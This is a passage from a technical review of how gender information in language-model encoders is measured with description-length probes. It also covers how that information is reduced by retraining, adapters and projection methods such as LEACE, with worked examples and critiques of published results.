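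Description length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, on the first layer above the embeddings, accuracy was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings. Compression was 58.8 for the trained model and 38.5 for the random one.

The probe compresses even random labels in these experiments. Their compression of 7.11 is far above 1 because a probe that learns a word's random tag can reuse it whenever the word appears again. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the same kind of probing to a different type of model, sets a stricter standard, under which the control task should take about as many bits as the uniform code, or more.

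Voita and Titov also tested a variational code. As *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) explains, its total length is the code length of the labels plus a penalty for the probe's complexity. On layer 2, it gave compression values similar to the online code's, 49.67 for real tags and 8.33 for random ones. The method also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. It left 75 and 41 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 308 and 481 for random tags. The agreement between the two codes suggests that learning from few examples and needing only a small probe both reflect how regular the relation between vectors and labels is. To measure gender information, Orgad and colleagues, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, use the online code, which works with an ordinary probe.

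### From compression to bits per label

With two classes, log₂ K = 1, so the uniform code needs exactly n bits. The definition of compression then becomes C = n / L_online, and rearranging it gives

L_online / n = 1 / C

The average cost of a gender label, in bits, is therefore 1 divided by the compression:

| Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
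| 20 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.04 |

An increase in compression from 2 to 4 saves 0.25 bits per label, while an increase from 20 to 25 saves only 0.01. For small changes in compression C, the saving is approximately the change divided by C². A graph of compression values can therefore make two encoders look very different even when a probe predicts gender almost perfectly from both. At a compression of 10, the probe typically gives the correct gender a probability of about 0.93, and at 20 about 0.97. These averages include the early blocks, which take more bits per label, so the final probe usually does better.

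The conversion holds for any mix of women and men in the data, but an uneven mix makes compression misleading. If 90% of the labels were male, a probe that ignored the vectors and always gave "male" a probability of 0.9 would need only 0.47 bits per label. Its compression would be 2.13, even though it used no gender information from the encoder. Orgad and colleagues avoid this problem by probing a set of biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, also balanced the two classes in their probing data, although they studied biases unrelated to gender.

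Mendelson and Belinkov define compression as this report does, as the uniform length divided by the online length. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the inverse ratio, but their results fit the usual definition. They report a value of 23.08 for the last layer of the larger BERT and treat higher values as more gender information. Sending a label takes 1 bit without a probe, so this value means 0.043 bits per label with the probe under the usual definition, but 23 bits under the printed one.

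### Comparing values of compression

Voita and Titov show that the average saving from a probe cannot exceed the mutual information between the vectors and the labels, which is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. For equal numbers of women and men, this means

1 − 1/C ≤ I(gender; vectors) ≤ 1

In the invented example, the savings are 0.73 bits for encoder A and 0.61 bits for encoder B. These are lower limits, and both encoders could contain the full 1 bit, so low compression does not show that gender information is absent. High compression is good evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

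Compression also depends on the size of the dataset, because the bits used to encode the early blocks become a smaller share of the total as more labels follow. Suppose the example continued with another 9,000 labels at 0.1 bits each. The totals would be 1,170 and 1,290 bits, and compression would rise to 8.55 for encoder A and 7.75 for encoder B. Both values are much higher and the ratio between them is smaller, even though the encoders are the same.

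A larger dataset can reverse the ranking of two representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest description length, 885 against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's was much shorter than layer 0's, at 52,649 against 92,403. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target level of error in advance and measuring how hard it is to reach. Once there is enough data to reach the target, adding more doesn't change the result.

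Compression also depends on how the data is divided into blocks. Voita and Titov's first block holds 0.1% of the data, while Orgad and colleagues' holds 2%. The labels in the first block are always encoded without compression, at one bit each when there are two classes, so even a perfect probe could not exceed a compression of 1,000 with the first division or 50 with the second. Compression values from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the data, the probe and the blocks all match.

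Even within one study, compression can vary a lot between training runs. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on occupation prediction with ten random seeds and measured an average compression of 4.12, with a standard deviation of 1.24. A one-point difference between two individual models could easily be chance.

Compression can also fall below 1. Orgad and colleagues measured 0.96 for pretrained RoBERTa and 0.83 for an untrained version when they probed the profession words. A compression of 0.83 corresponds to 1.2 bits per label, so the probe's predictions for new professions were worse than assigning each gender a probability of 0.5.

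An untrained network is a useful baseline for gender because much of the information is already in the text. On the biographies, Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.61 for untrained RoBERTa and 10.12 for the pretrained model, or about 0.18 and 0.10 bits per label. The untrained model cannot have learned any stereotypes, but words such as "she" still affect its vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore count a layer as biased only if its compression exceeds that of the same layer in an untrained network by more than a set threshold. All the pretrained models they tested had their highest compression in the last layer. In lower layers, the untrained networks sometimes had higher compression than the pretrained ones. This baseline helps separate what pretraining adds from what any network would pass on, but it does not separate factual gender from stereotype, because pretraining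 can also make a pronoun easier to read from the vector.

### The choice of probe

A weak probe can miss information that a stronger one finds. Suppose an encoder gives biographies of women the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and biographies of men (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. The product of the two numbers always identifies the gender, since it is 1 for women and −1 for men. But no straight line separates the two groups, and a linear probe can do no better on average than to give each gender a probability of 0.5. Its compression would be about 1, as if the vectors contained no gender information. An MLP with a few hidden units could learn the product rule and reach a high compression on the same vectors.

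Hewitt and Liang found something similar in a real model, ELMo, when they trained probes to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy, while an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. They concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure was not available to the simpler probe, although the MLPs were also much better at memorising random answers.

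Orgad and colleagues used linear probes, so their compression values measure how easily a linear classifier can learn gender from the vectors. These values are relevant to their occupation task, which also uses a linear classification layer, but are less informative about systems that put a more complex classifier on top of the encoder. A researcher comparing an encoder before and after debiasing should use the same probe, data and blocks for both versions. To support a claim that the gender information is gone, the researcher also needs to try stronger probes.

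## Debiasing by retraining, dropout and adapters

Four widely used methods debias an encoder by retraining it or training it further. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the training text, higher dropout adds noise during training, ADELE trains a small set of extra parameters, and the orthogonality loss gives the model a new objective. A model can do well on the training objective of any of these methods while its vectors still encode gender, and CDA's objective rewards encoding it.

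### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps the gendered words in a text for their counterparts of the other gender. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied it to sentences from English Wikipedia, using a list of word pairs such as "man" and "woman". For example, "the man who pioneered the church" became "the woman who pioneered the church". They then pretrained the larger BERT from scratch on both the original and swapped sentences for a million steps, with the usual objective of predicting hidden words. In a variant that needed less compute, they continued training the public BERT on the swapped sentences alone. This variant moved their bias measures further, but it sometimes overshot and linked professions to the opposite gender.

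CDA keeps gendered words in the text. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) describes its usual aim as making female and male words equally frequent. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar instead describe CDA as replacing gendered words with neutral ones, which is a different procedure. Gender information would rarely help a model trained only on neutral text.

Adding a gender-swapped copy of each training sentence removes the reward for stereotyping. "The nurse said that ___ was tired" then occurs equally often with "she" and "he", so the best prediction is 0.5 for each and the word "nurse" no longer helps. But many sentences also state a gender somewhere else. For example, "The nurse forgot her keys because she was tired" is paired with "The nurse forgot his keys because he was tired". If training hides the last pronoun, the possessive indicates the missing pronoun in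 both versions. A model can therefore predict it almost perfectly by carrying the gender of "her" or "his" to the gap, and has to guess without that information.

The size of this reward is easy to calculate. Suppose that 90% of the pronouns for nurses in the original text are "she". A model that relies on the word "nurse" alone then needs, on average,

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

for each hidden pronoun, while a model that reads the possessive needs almost none. After swapping, "nurse" is useless as a clue and the first model needs a full bit. The benefit of tracking the stated gender has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. In general, where another word gives the gender away, the benefit equals H(gender | occupation), the uncertainty about gender that remains once the occupation is known, and CDA raises it to its maximum. The training therefore weakens the link between occupations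 and pronouns, but gives the model more reason to keep track of factual gender.

The word list also limits CDA. Webster and colleagues measured associations with DisCo, which has the model fill a gap in templates such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The score is the number of words per template that the model offers significantly more often for one gender. CDA cut the score from 1.0 to 0.1 for templates with gendered nouns, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for templates with first names, which were not on the list. In a follow-up, Webster and colleagues replaced only names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each new name at random. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the score for names from N to Z, which were not replaced, also fell, from 2.5 to 2.0. The researchers suggest that CDA weakens the link between a sentence's context and some general concept of gender, which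 would mean the concept itself is still in the model.

### Higher dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single value. BERT normally drops 10% of its attention weights and 10% of its hidden activations. Webster and colleagues raised these rates to 15% and 20% respectively. They kept the training text and objective unchanged, and hoped the noise would disrupt the attention mechanism through which the model learns associations between words.

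For BERT, this was an extra phase of 100,000 steps on a sample of Wikipedia, starting from the public model, as *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) also points out. Later papers often describe it as a change to pretraining, but only the CDA model was trained from scratch.

Dropout removes hidden values at random, whether or not they encode gender. The training text still pairs nurses with "she", and the model still predicts better if it tracks both the stereotype and the stated gender. Dropout makes both harder to use, but a network can compensate by storing the same information in several places. At a dropout rate of 20%, a single value that encodes gender is removed in 20% of training steps, while four values that each encode it are all removed together in only 0.16%. Such copies would make gender easier for a probe to find. Whether BERT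 stores them is untested, but it would be consistent with the increase in compression that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found after dropout in one model.

Webster and colleagues compared both methods with the original larger BERT. Lower values are better throughout:

| Measure | Original | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
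| Pronoun resolution (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sentence similarity (correlation) | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Bias in Bios (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The two correlations measure how closely the model's treatment of professions follows the share of women in each one. For example, a biased model might rate "A nurse is walking" as more similar to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". The slope measures how much the gap in true positive rates between women and men changes with a profession's gender balance.

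Both methods improved everything except the slope. Webster and colleagues warn that the biographies contain mislabelled examples. They also suggest that the measures reflect different goals. A model with no concept of gender would score zero on the first four, but a model could perform equally well on women's and men's biographies while still encoding differences in how people describe them. Dropout also reduced accuracy on pronoun resolution from 0.93 to 0.88, compared with 0.92 for CDA.

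### ADELE adapters

Pretraining BERT again for every kind of bias is expensive. Lauscher and colleagues therefore froze the smaller BERT and inserted a small trainable network, called an adapter, into each of its 12 layers. They named the method ADELE. Each adapter computes

Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r

Here h and r are two versions of a token's vector inside the layer, D shrinks h from 768 numbers to 48, g is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to 768. The adapter adds U's output to r and passes on the sum. D and U each contain 768 × 48 weights per layer, so across 12 layers ADELE trains 884,736 parameters and leaves BERT's own 110 million unchanged.

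The objective is the same as in CDA. Lauscher and colleagues took a third of a corpus similar to BERT's original training corpus, swapped 193 pairs of gendered words, and trained the adapters to predict hidden words in about 105 million sentences. They trained the adapters on the original sentences before the swapped ones.

The argument about CDA applies here as well, because training on the swapped text still rewards a model for tracking stated gender. The adapter's design can also preserve gender information. The frozen layers compute what they always did, and r goes straight through the adapter. In any one layer, the correction can change at most 48 of the vector's 768 dimensions, so at least 720 pass through unaltered. Later layers then process the corrected vectors, so their contents can still change a good deal, but ADELE's objective has no term to push gender out of them.

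On a test of sentences about professions, ADELE cut the average difference between male and female associations from 1.33 to 0.39. Lauscher and colleagues also tested the vectors with a WEAT test that compares how close male and female words are to science words and art words. BERT's effect size was 0.79, which was not statistically significant. With ADELE it was −0.98, a significant association in the opposite direction. If the adapters had removed gender from these vectors, the effect size should have moved towards zero. The reversal may have happened because the adapters were trained on the swapped text last, since Webster and colleagues also found reversals when they trained on swapped sentences alone.

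### The orthogonality loss

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, change the objective itself. They start with a list of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and a list of words that should be neutral, mostly occupations. For each gendered word a, they average its vectors in layer i over many sentences to get a fixed vector vᵢ(a). The first part of the loss penalises any overlap between these averages and the vectors of the occupation words:

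Lᵢ = Σ (vᵢ(a) · Eᵢ(t, x))²

Eᵢ(t, x) is the vector of occupation word t in sentence x, and the sum runs over all occupation words, their sentences and all gendered words. The loss is zero when every occupation vector is orthogonal, or at right angles, to every gendered average. The second part applies to sentences that contain gendered words and penalises any change from the original model:

L_reg = Σ ‖Eᵢ(w, x) − Eᵢ(w, x; original)‖²

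This sum covers every word and every layer. The full loss is L = 0.2 Lᵢ + 0.8 L_reg, and Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights by search. Training adjusts all the encoder's parameters.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call Kaneko and Bollegala's method "orthogonal projection" and describe it as removing gender components through linear projections. Kaneko and Bollegala also use the word "projection", but they never compute one. A projection subtracts a chosen component from a vector by a fixed formula, whereas their loss only pushes certain vectors toward being orthogonal during training, and this may not hold for new words or sentences.

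The method is designed to neutralise "nurse" while preserving "she", which is sensible for a model that needs factual gender. The second part of the loss, which has four times the weight of the first, penalises changes to the model's vectors in any sentence with a gendered word. A biography that says "she" is made up of such sentences, so a probe on biographies with pronouns should find gender about as easily as before.

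Kaneko and Bollegala tested five encoders with three gender versions of SEAT. In their best setting, which applied the loss to the occupation words in every layer, BERT's effect sizes fell from 1.04, 0.18 and 0.81 to 0.68, −0.09 and 0.60. The two large effects were still significant, even though the method had been tuned on data from one of the three tests. BERT's average score on five language tasks hardly changed, from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7. It fell further, to 66.5, when they picked the two word lists at random, so most of the damage seems to come from the extra training itself.

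### Gender from layer to layer

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested all four methods with the same probe. They began with ordinary pretrained models: the smaller and larger BERT, the smaller RoBERTa, and JINA Embeddings, a newer encoder that many search systems use. They trained probes on the Bias in Bios biographies, measured compression separately at every layer, and repeated the procedure on untrained copies with random parameters. ALBERT and a small version of JINA gave similar results.

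In the first layer, compression of gender information was low in the smaller BERT and high in the larger one. Across the models, compression then fell until near the end of the network, where it was well below that of the untrained copy, and rose to its highest value in the final layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that the early layers reduce gender information in favour of general features of language, and that the later layers restore and amplify it.

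A later layer cannot bring back information about the text that the layer below has lost, because it computes its vectors only from that layer's vectors. It can, however, make gender easier to extract from the particular vector that the probe reads, for example when attention moves gender there from the vectors of the pronouns. Pretraining encourages this near the end of the model. At a gap, the output layer chooses between "he" and "she" with a weighted sum of the final vector's numbers, so that vector needs to hold gender in a form that a weighted sum can use.

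To judge a debiasing method, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar require that in every layer l

C_debiased(l) ≤ min(C_original(l), C_untrained(l) + δ)

C is compression and δ is a small tolerance. The debiased model's C must be no higher than the original model's and at most δ higher than the untrained network's.

The rule is strict in some layers and lenient in others. In an invented example with δ = 1, a middle layer has a compression of 6 in the original network and 9 in the untrained one, so the limit is 6. A debiased model with 6.2 fails, even though gender is harder to extract from it than from random parameters. With 12 or 24 layers, small chance differences could easily cause a failure in at least one. If the final layer has a compression of 23 in the original and 9 in the untrained network, the limit is 10. A debiased model with a compression of 10 passes, although a gender label then takes only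 0.1 bits to encode. The rule tests whether training has made gender easier to extract than in an untrained network, so a method can pass without hiding gender from a probe.

### Benchmark scores and compression compared

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied the four methods to the smaller BERT and RoBERTa models after pretraining. For the larger BERT, they compared CDA and dropout at two stages, during and after pretraining. They scored every model on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and DiFair to check that the debiasing had worked. The table lists those scores with the final-layer compression. The paper gives exact compression values in five cases and plots the others. The last column is 1 divided by the compression.

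| Model | Method | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet ICAT (ideal 100) | DiFair GNS (ideal 100) | Final-layer compression | Bits per gender label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | None | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| | CDA | 51.15 | 72.98 | 86.44 | – | – |
| | Dropout | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 | 24.63 | 0.041 |
| | Orthogonality loss | 53.44 | 66.00 | 60.46 | – | – |
| | ADELE | 54.20 | 64.76 | 80.21 | – | – |
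| RoBERTa, smaller | None | 54.96 | 66.50 | 73.38 | – | – |
| | CDA | 51.15 | 63.59 | 82.58 | – | – |
| | Dropout | 53.44 | 69.26 | 78.90 | – | – |
| | Orthogonality loss | 51.53 | 69.19 | 80.27 | – | – |
| | ADELE | 49.62 | 65.88 | 70.67 | – | – |
| BERT, larger | None | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| | CDA in pretraining | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| | Dropout in pretraining | 46.56 | 54.95 | 91.09 | – | – |
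| | Post-hoc CDA | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| | Post-hoc dropout | 57.63 | 67.45 | 64.03 | – | – |

The larger BERT gives the clearest comparison. CDA in pretraining and post-hoc CDA produced models with similar scores on DiFair (84.26 and 84.56) and StereoSet (70.59 and 69.14). Their CrowS-Pairs scores differ by 3 points, or eight sentence pairs. Yet compression was 11.98 in one and 20.34 in the other, a difference barely reflected in the benchmark scores.

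With post-hoc dropout, the smaller BERT improved on all three benchmarks but worsened on compression, which rose from 23.47 to 24.63.

CDA in pretraining roughly halved compression, but the change looks much smaller in bits. Sending 1,000 gender labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe, about 43 with vectors from the original larger BERT, and about 83 with vectors from the retrained model. Retraining therefore undid only about 4% of the reduction that the original vectors gave. A probe on the retrained model's final layer typically gives the correct gender a probability of 0.94, down from 0.97 for the original.

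The halving is still a real difference in how quickly a probe learns, and the argument about training objectives helps explain why it isn't larger. Swapping weakens the indirect clues in a biography, such as an occupation or topic usually associated with one gender. The pronouns remain, and the training objective still rewards the model for encoding them. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment does not separate the two kinds of clue.

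### Problems with the conclusions

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report that every debiased model improved on at least two of the three benchmarks, but their scores show one exception. ADELE improved RoBERTa's CrowS-Pairs score, moving it closer to 50, but lowered its other two scores. Of the other eleven debiased models, six improved on all three benchmarks and five improved on two.

The disagreements are sometimes large. Dropout during pretraining gave the larger BERT the best DiFair score of all fifteen models and the worst StereoSet score, and lowered its CrowS-Pairs score to below 50. General damage to the model could explain the whole pattern, because low probabilities for all gendered words raise the DiFair score and a loss of language ability lowers ICAT. Many of the CrowS-Pairs changes are too small to interpret. CDA in pretraining, the most effective method as measured by compression,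 changed the result by a net four pairs out of 262.

The summary of the probe results is also inconsistent. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call every method except CDA in pretraining ineffective, though they report mixed results for ADELE and for dropout in pretraining. Later they write that all the methods reduced gender encoding to some extent. Both statements can be true if each method lowered compression in some layers but did not meet the rule in others. In the final layer, however, post-hoc dropout raised the smaller BERT's compression.

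That increase is weak evidence that dropout made gender more readable. It amounts to 0.002 bits per label, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar do not report how much their results vary between training runs. The rise of 1.16 is also smaller than the standard deviation of 1.24 that Orgad and colleagues found between runs, although in a different setting. The result is much stronger evidence that dropout left gender readable.

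Two conclusions about architecture rest on very few models. The first is that RoBERTa inherently encodes less gender information than BERT. RoBERTa did have lower compression and better scores on all three benchmarks, but there was only one RoBERTa model, and it differs from BERT in training as well as design. The results do not support the second conclusion, that larger models store more gender information. In the final layer, the smaller BERT had slightly higher compression than the larger one (23.47 against 23.08), and the larger BERT scored better on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and worse only on DiFair. Webster and colleagues compared four sizes of BERT, from 29 to 334 million parameters, and found no systematic trend in their measures of gendered associations.

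The advice to debias during pretraining rather than afterwards depends mainly on one comparison in the larger BERT. A model pretrained again on text with swapped words also differs from the public model in its random initialization, and perhaps in the rest of its training text. To isolate the effect of swapping, a researcher would need to probe a second model pretrained in the same way on unswapped text.

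Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran a control of this kind on a small encoder trained on about 100 million words in about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made their corpus 59% larger. For the control, they added the same number of random duplicates instead. Swapping clearly curbed the growth of bias with four different random seeds, while duplication reduced bias only slightly. Both harmed language ability equally. Most of the improvement therefore came from the swapped words rather than the extra text. Trhlik and colleagues argue that debiasing before training reaches a model's inner representations, but they measured bias only with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet and did not test the representations with a probe.

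The biographies contain pronouns that state a person's gender, so high compression does not show that the stereotypes survived. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) designed a probe that tests for stereotypes more directly. They trained a classifier to separate the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. If the vectors held no stereotypical association, the classifier would match the stereotype only half the time.

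Tokpo and colleagues tested the CDA models that Webster and colleagues released, the orthogonality loss, and SentenceDebias, which subtracts gender directions from the finished vectors. They conclude that such methods can hide bias from the usual measures while leaving significant gender information in the vectors, with SentenceDebias as their strongest example. After CDA and the orthogonality loss, the classifier matched stereotypes less often but was more confident in its answers. The usual measures again disagreed for the larger BERT, where the orthogonality loss sharply reduced bias according to SEAT but increased it according to a measure based on word probabilities.

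## Removing gender directions from the vectors

A researcher can edit a trained model's vectors instead of retraining the model. The simplest edit removes each vector's component along a single direction that corresponds to gender. Researchers first did this with static word embeddings, and later methods apply stronger versions to the vectors of encoders such as BERT.

### The gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examines a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News. In this embedding, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". The difference between "she" and "he" therefore gives a scale on which to place other words. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those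 furthest towards "he" included "captain".

To find a more reliable direction than a single pair gives, Gonen and Goldberg explain in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), the method takes the differences for ten gendered pairs and computes the direction that best summarises them. Call this direction g and scale it to length 1. Every word that is not gendered by definition then gets a new vector:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

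For a neutral word with vector w, the method subtracts the component along the gender direction g, so w · g becomes zero. The method is meant to remove stereotypical associations but keep factual gender, so words such as "mother" and "queen" stay gendered. It also adjusts dozens of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", so that a neutral word such as "nurse" is equally close to both members.

GN-GloVe, from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), separates gender information from the rest of the vector during training. It changes the objective of GloVe, another method for learning static embeddings, so that female and male seed words differ in the last coordinate. It also pushes the rest of each neutral word's vector to be orthogonal to the gender direction, the same idea as in the orthogonality loss for encoders. A user who wants gender-neutral vectors drops the last coordinate.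 The paper reports 35% less bias than in ordinary GloVe. GN-GloVe was also better at recognising word pairs that differ in gender by definition, matching them to "he" and "she" 97.7% of the time, against 80.2% for GloVe.

### Words that stay together

A two-coordinate example shows what such a projection can miss. The first coordinate is a word's position along the gender direction, with negative values for female. The second reflects other properties of the word, such as whether it occurs in texts about offices and clinics or about ships and crews.

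| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| captain | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

After the projection, none of the three words leans towards "he" or "she". But "nurse" is still closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". The distances are 0.2 and 1.6, compared with 0.28 and 2.0 before. A classifier can use the sign of the second coordinate to identify the words that used to lean female.

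The same thing happens with 300 dimensions. For two neutral words u and v, the similarity after projection is

u′ · v′ = u · v − (u · g)(v · g)

If two words each have a component of 0.3 along g, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.09, the product of the two components. This product is smaller for words with weaker gender associations, so most pairs of words keep nearly all of their similarity, and words that were grouped by stereotype remain neighbours.

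Gonen and Goldberg measured how much of the original association survives. They took the published embeddings, removed the words on each method's list of gendered words, and labelled the rest by their original component along "he" minus "she". The labels therefore record the lean that each method was supposed to remove. They then ran four tests:

| Test | Before projection | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
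|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear classifier (%) | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The first test sorts the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two clusters with k-means, which groups vectors by distance without using the gender labels. The second trains a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly gendered words and tests it on the other 4,000. The last two count how many of a word's nearest neighbours originally leaned male and correlate that number with the word's original lean. After projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

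Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests using first names instead of words such as "girl" and "her", which the debiasing methods handle well. Female names were still significantly closer to family and arts words, and male names to career, mathematics and science words. The weakest result, for science after projection, had a p-value of 0.047.

The projection did have some effect, raising the classifier's error rate from 1.75% to 11.12%. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also anticipated part of the problem. They call links between neutral words that arise from gender "indirect bias", and estimate that gender accounts for 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of a scale from softball to football. Gonen and Goldberg object that Bolukbasi and colleagues never measured how widespread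 such links were and offered no method aimed at them.

Another objection is that some of these words are related by topic, so an embedding with no gender associations would probably still group them. The most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male include "training camp" and "rookie". Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. The tests also cover the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary. The classifier test uses 5,000 of the 26,189 words that remained in the projected embedding, or about a fifth.

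Gonen and Goldberg's argument doesn't depend on why the words group together. They are concerned that a résumé classifier trained on hiring decisions that favored men can learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés, even without access to "he" or "she". It can then extend that preference to similar words it has not seen. In their view, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association, and removing that direction leaves most of the association in place.

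### Making the means equal

K-means with two clusters divides the space along a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have matched its 92.5% accuracy on the same words. The projection therefore left gender information that a linear classifier could recover. Later methods choose the directions to remove using examples labelled by gender, such as biographies, and try to make linear classification of gender impossible.

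Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process on what remains until new classifiers do no better than guessing. RLACE trains a linear classifier to predict gender from projected vectors, while adjusting the projection to make that prediction as hard as possible.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula. It rests on a proof that linear erasure holds exactly when both genders have the same mean vector:

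E[h | female] = E[h | male]

Equal mean vectors for women and men are sufficient because the training loss of a linear classifier with score w · h + b is convex. Replacing the scores within a group by their average therefore never raises the group's average loss. If the mean vectors are equal, both groups have the same average score, so this replacement gives everyone the same score, regardless of their vector. The original classifier cannot have a lower loss than this constant guess. Equal means are also necessary, because if they differ, a classifier with a small weight along the difference does better than guessing.

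With two genders, the means differ along a single line, so removing one dimension is enough. There are many ways to remove it, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, W rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, P picks out the direction linked to gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The paper illustrates the advantage with a vector whose first coordinate a is 1 or −1 at random and whose second is a + z, where z is 1 or −1 depending on the label to be erased. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes the label, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a, which also removes the label, but the average squared change is only 1 because the first coordinate supplies the part of the second that doesn't depend on the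 label.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" compares LEACE, RLACE and INLP on BERT's summary vectors for Bias in Bios. LEACE reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to chance with a small change to the vectors. RLACE came close but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did not reach chance with a small change. In a separate test on 18 parts of speech, INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier still did better than chance after INLP.

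Erasing gender with LEACE reduced the occupation classifier's accuracy slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between women and men across occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

Unlike the original projection, which did not remove gender from words such as "queen", these methods target factual gender directly. On Bias in Bios, they erase information about the pronoun-based gender label from each biography's vector. This also removes stereotypical associations to the extent that they help a linear classifier predict the label.

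Editing only the final vector also leaves gender information in all the earlier layers. *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which edits every layer in order so that each one computes from vectors with the concept already removed. The paper tested this on parts of speech and left narrower concepts to later work. Researchers have since removed gender directions while a model generates text.

### Gaps in the linear guarantee

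The four-point example from the discussion of probes shows how much gender information can remain after LEACE. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. The mean is (0, 0) for both genders, so LEACE's condition already holds and the method would change nothing. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, can only predict a probability of 0.5 for every point, but the product of the coordinates still identifies gender exactly.

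Even a linear rule can do better than chance here, because the guarantee covers the loss, not the accuracy of every threshold. The rule "female if the coordinates add up to more than 1" is right for all men and for women at (1, 1) but wrong for women at (−1, −1), so its accuracy is 75%. Logistic regression never learns this rule, because any weights that push (1, 1) toward female push (−1, −1) equally toward male, and the added loss at (−1, −1) outweighs the reduction at (1, 1). But if an employer used the sum as a score and accepted everyone above 1, half the women and none of the men would be accepted, even though the average score is 0 for both groups.

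In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call vectors "guarded" against a family of classifiers if no member of the family can predict gender from them noticeably better than a guess that ignores them. They ask whether, after erasure has made vectors guarded, the decisions of a new classifier trained on them for another purpose can still reveal gender.

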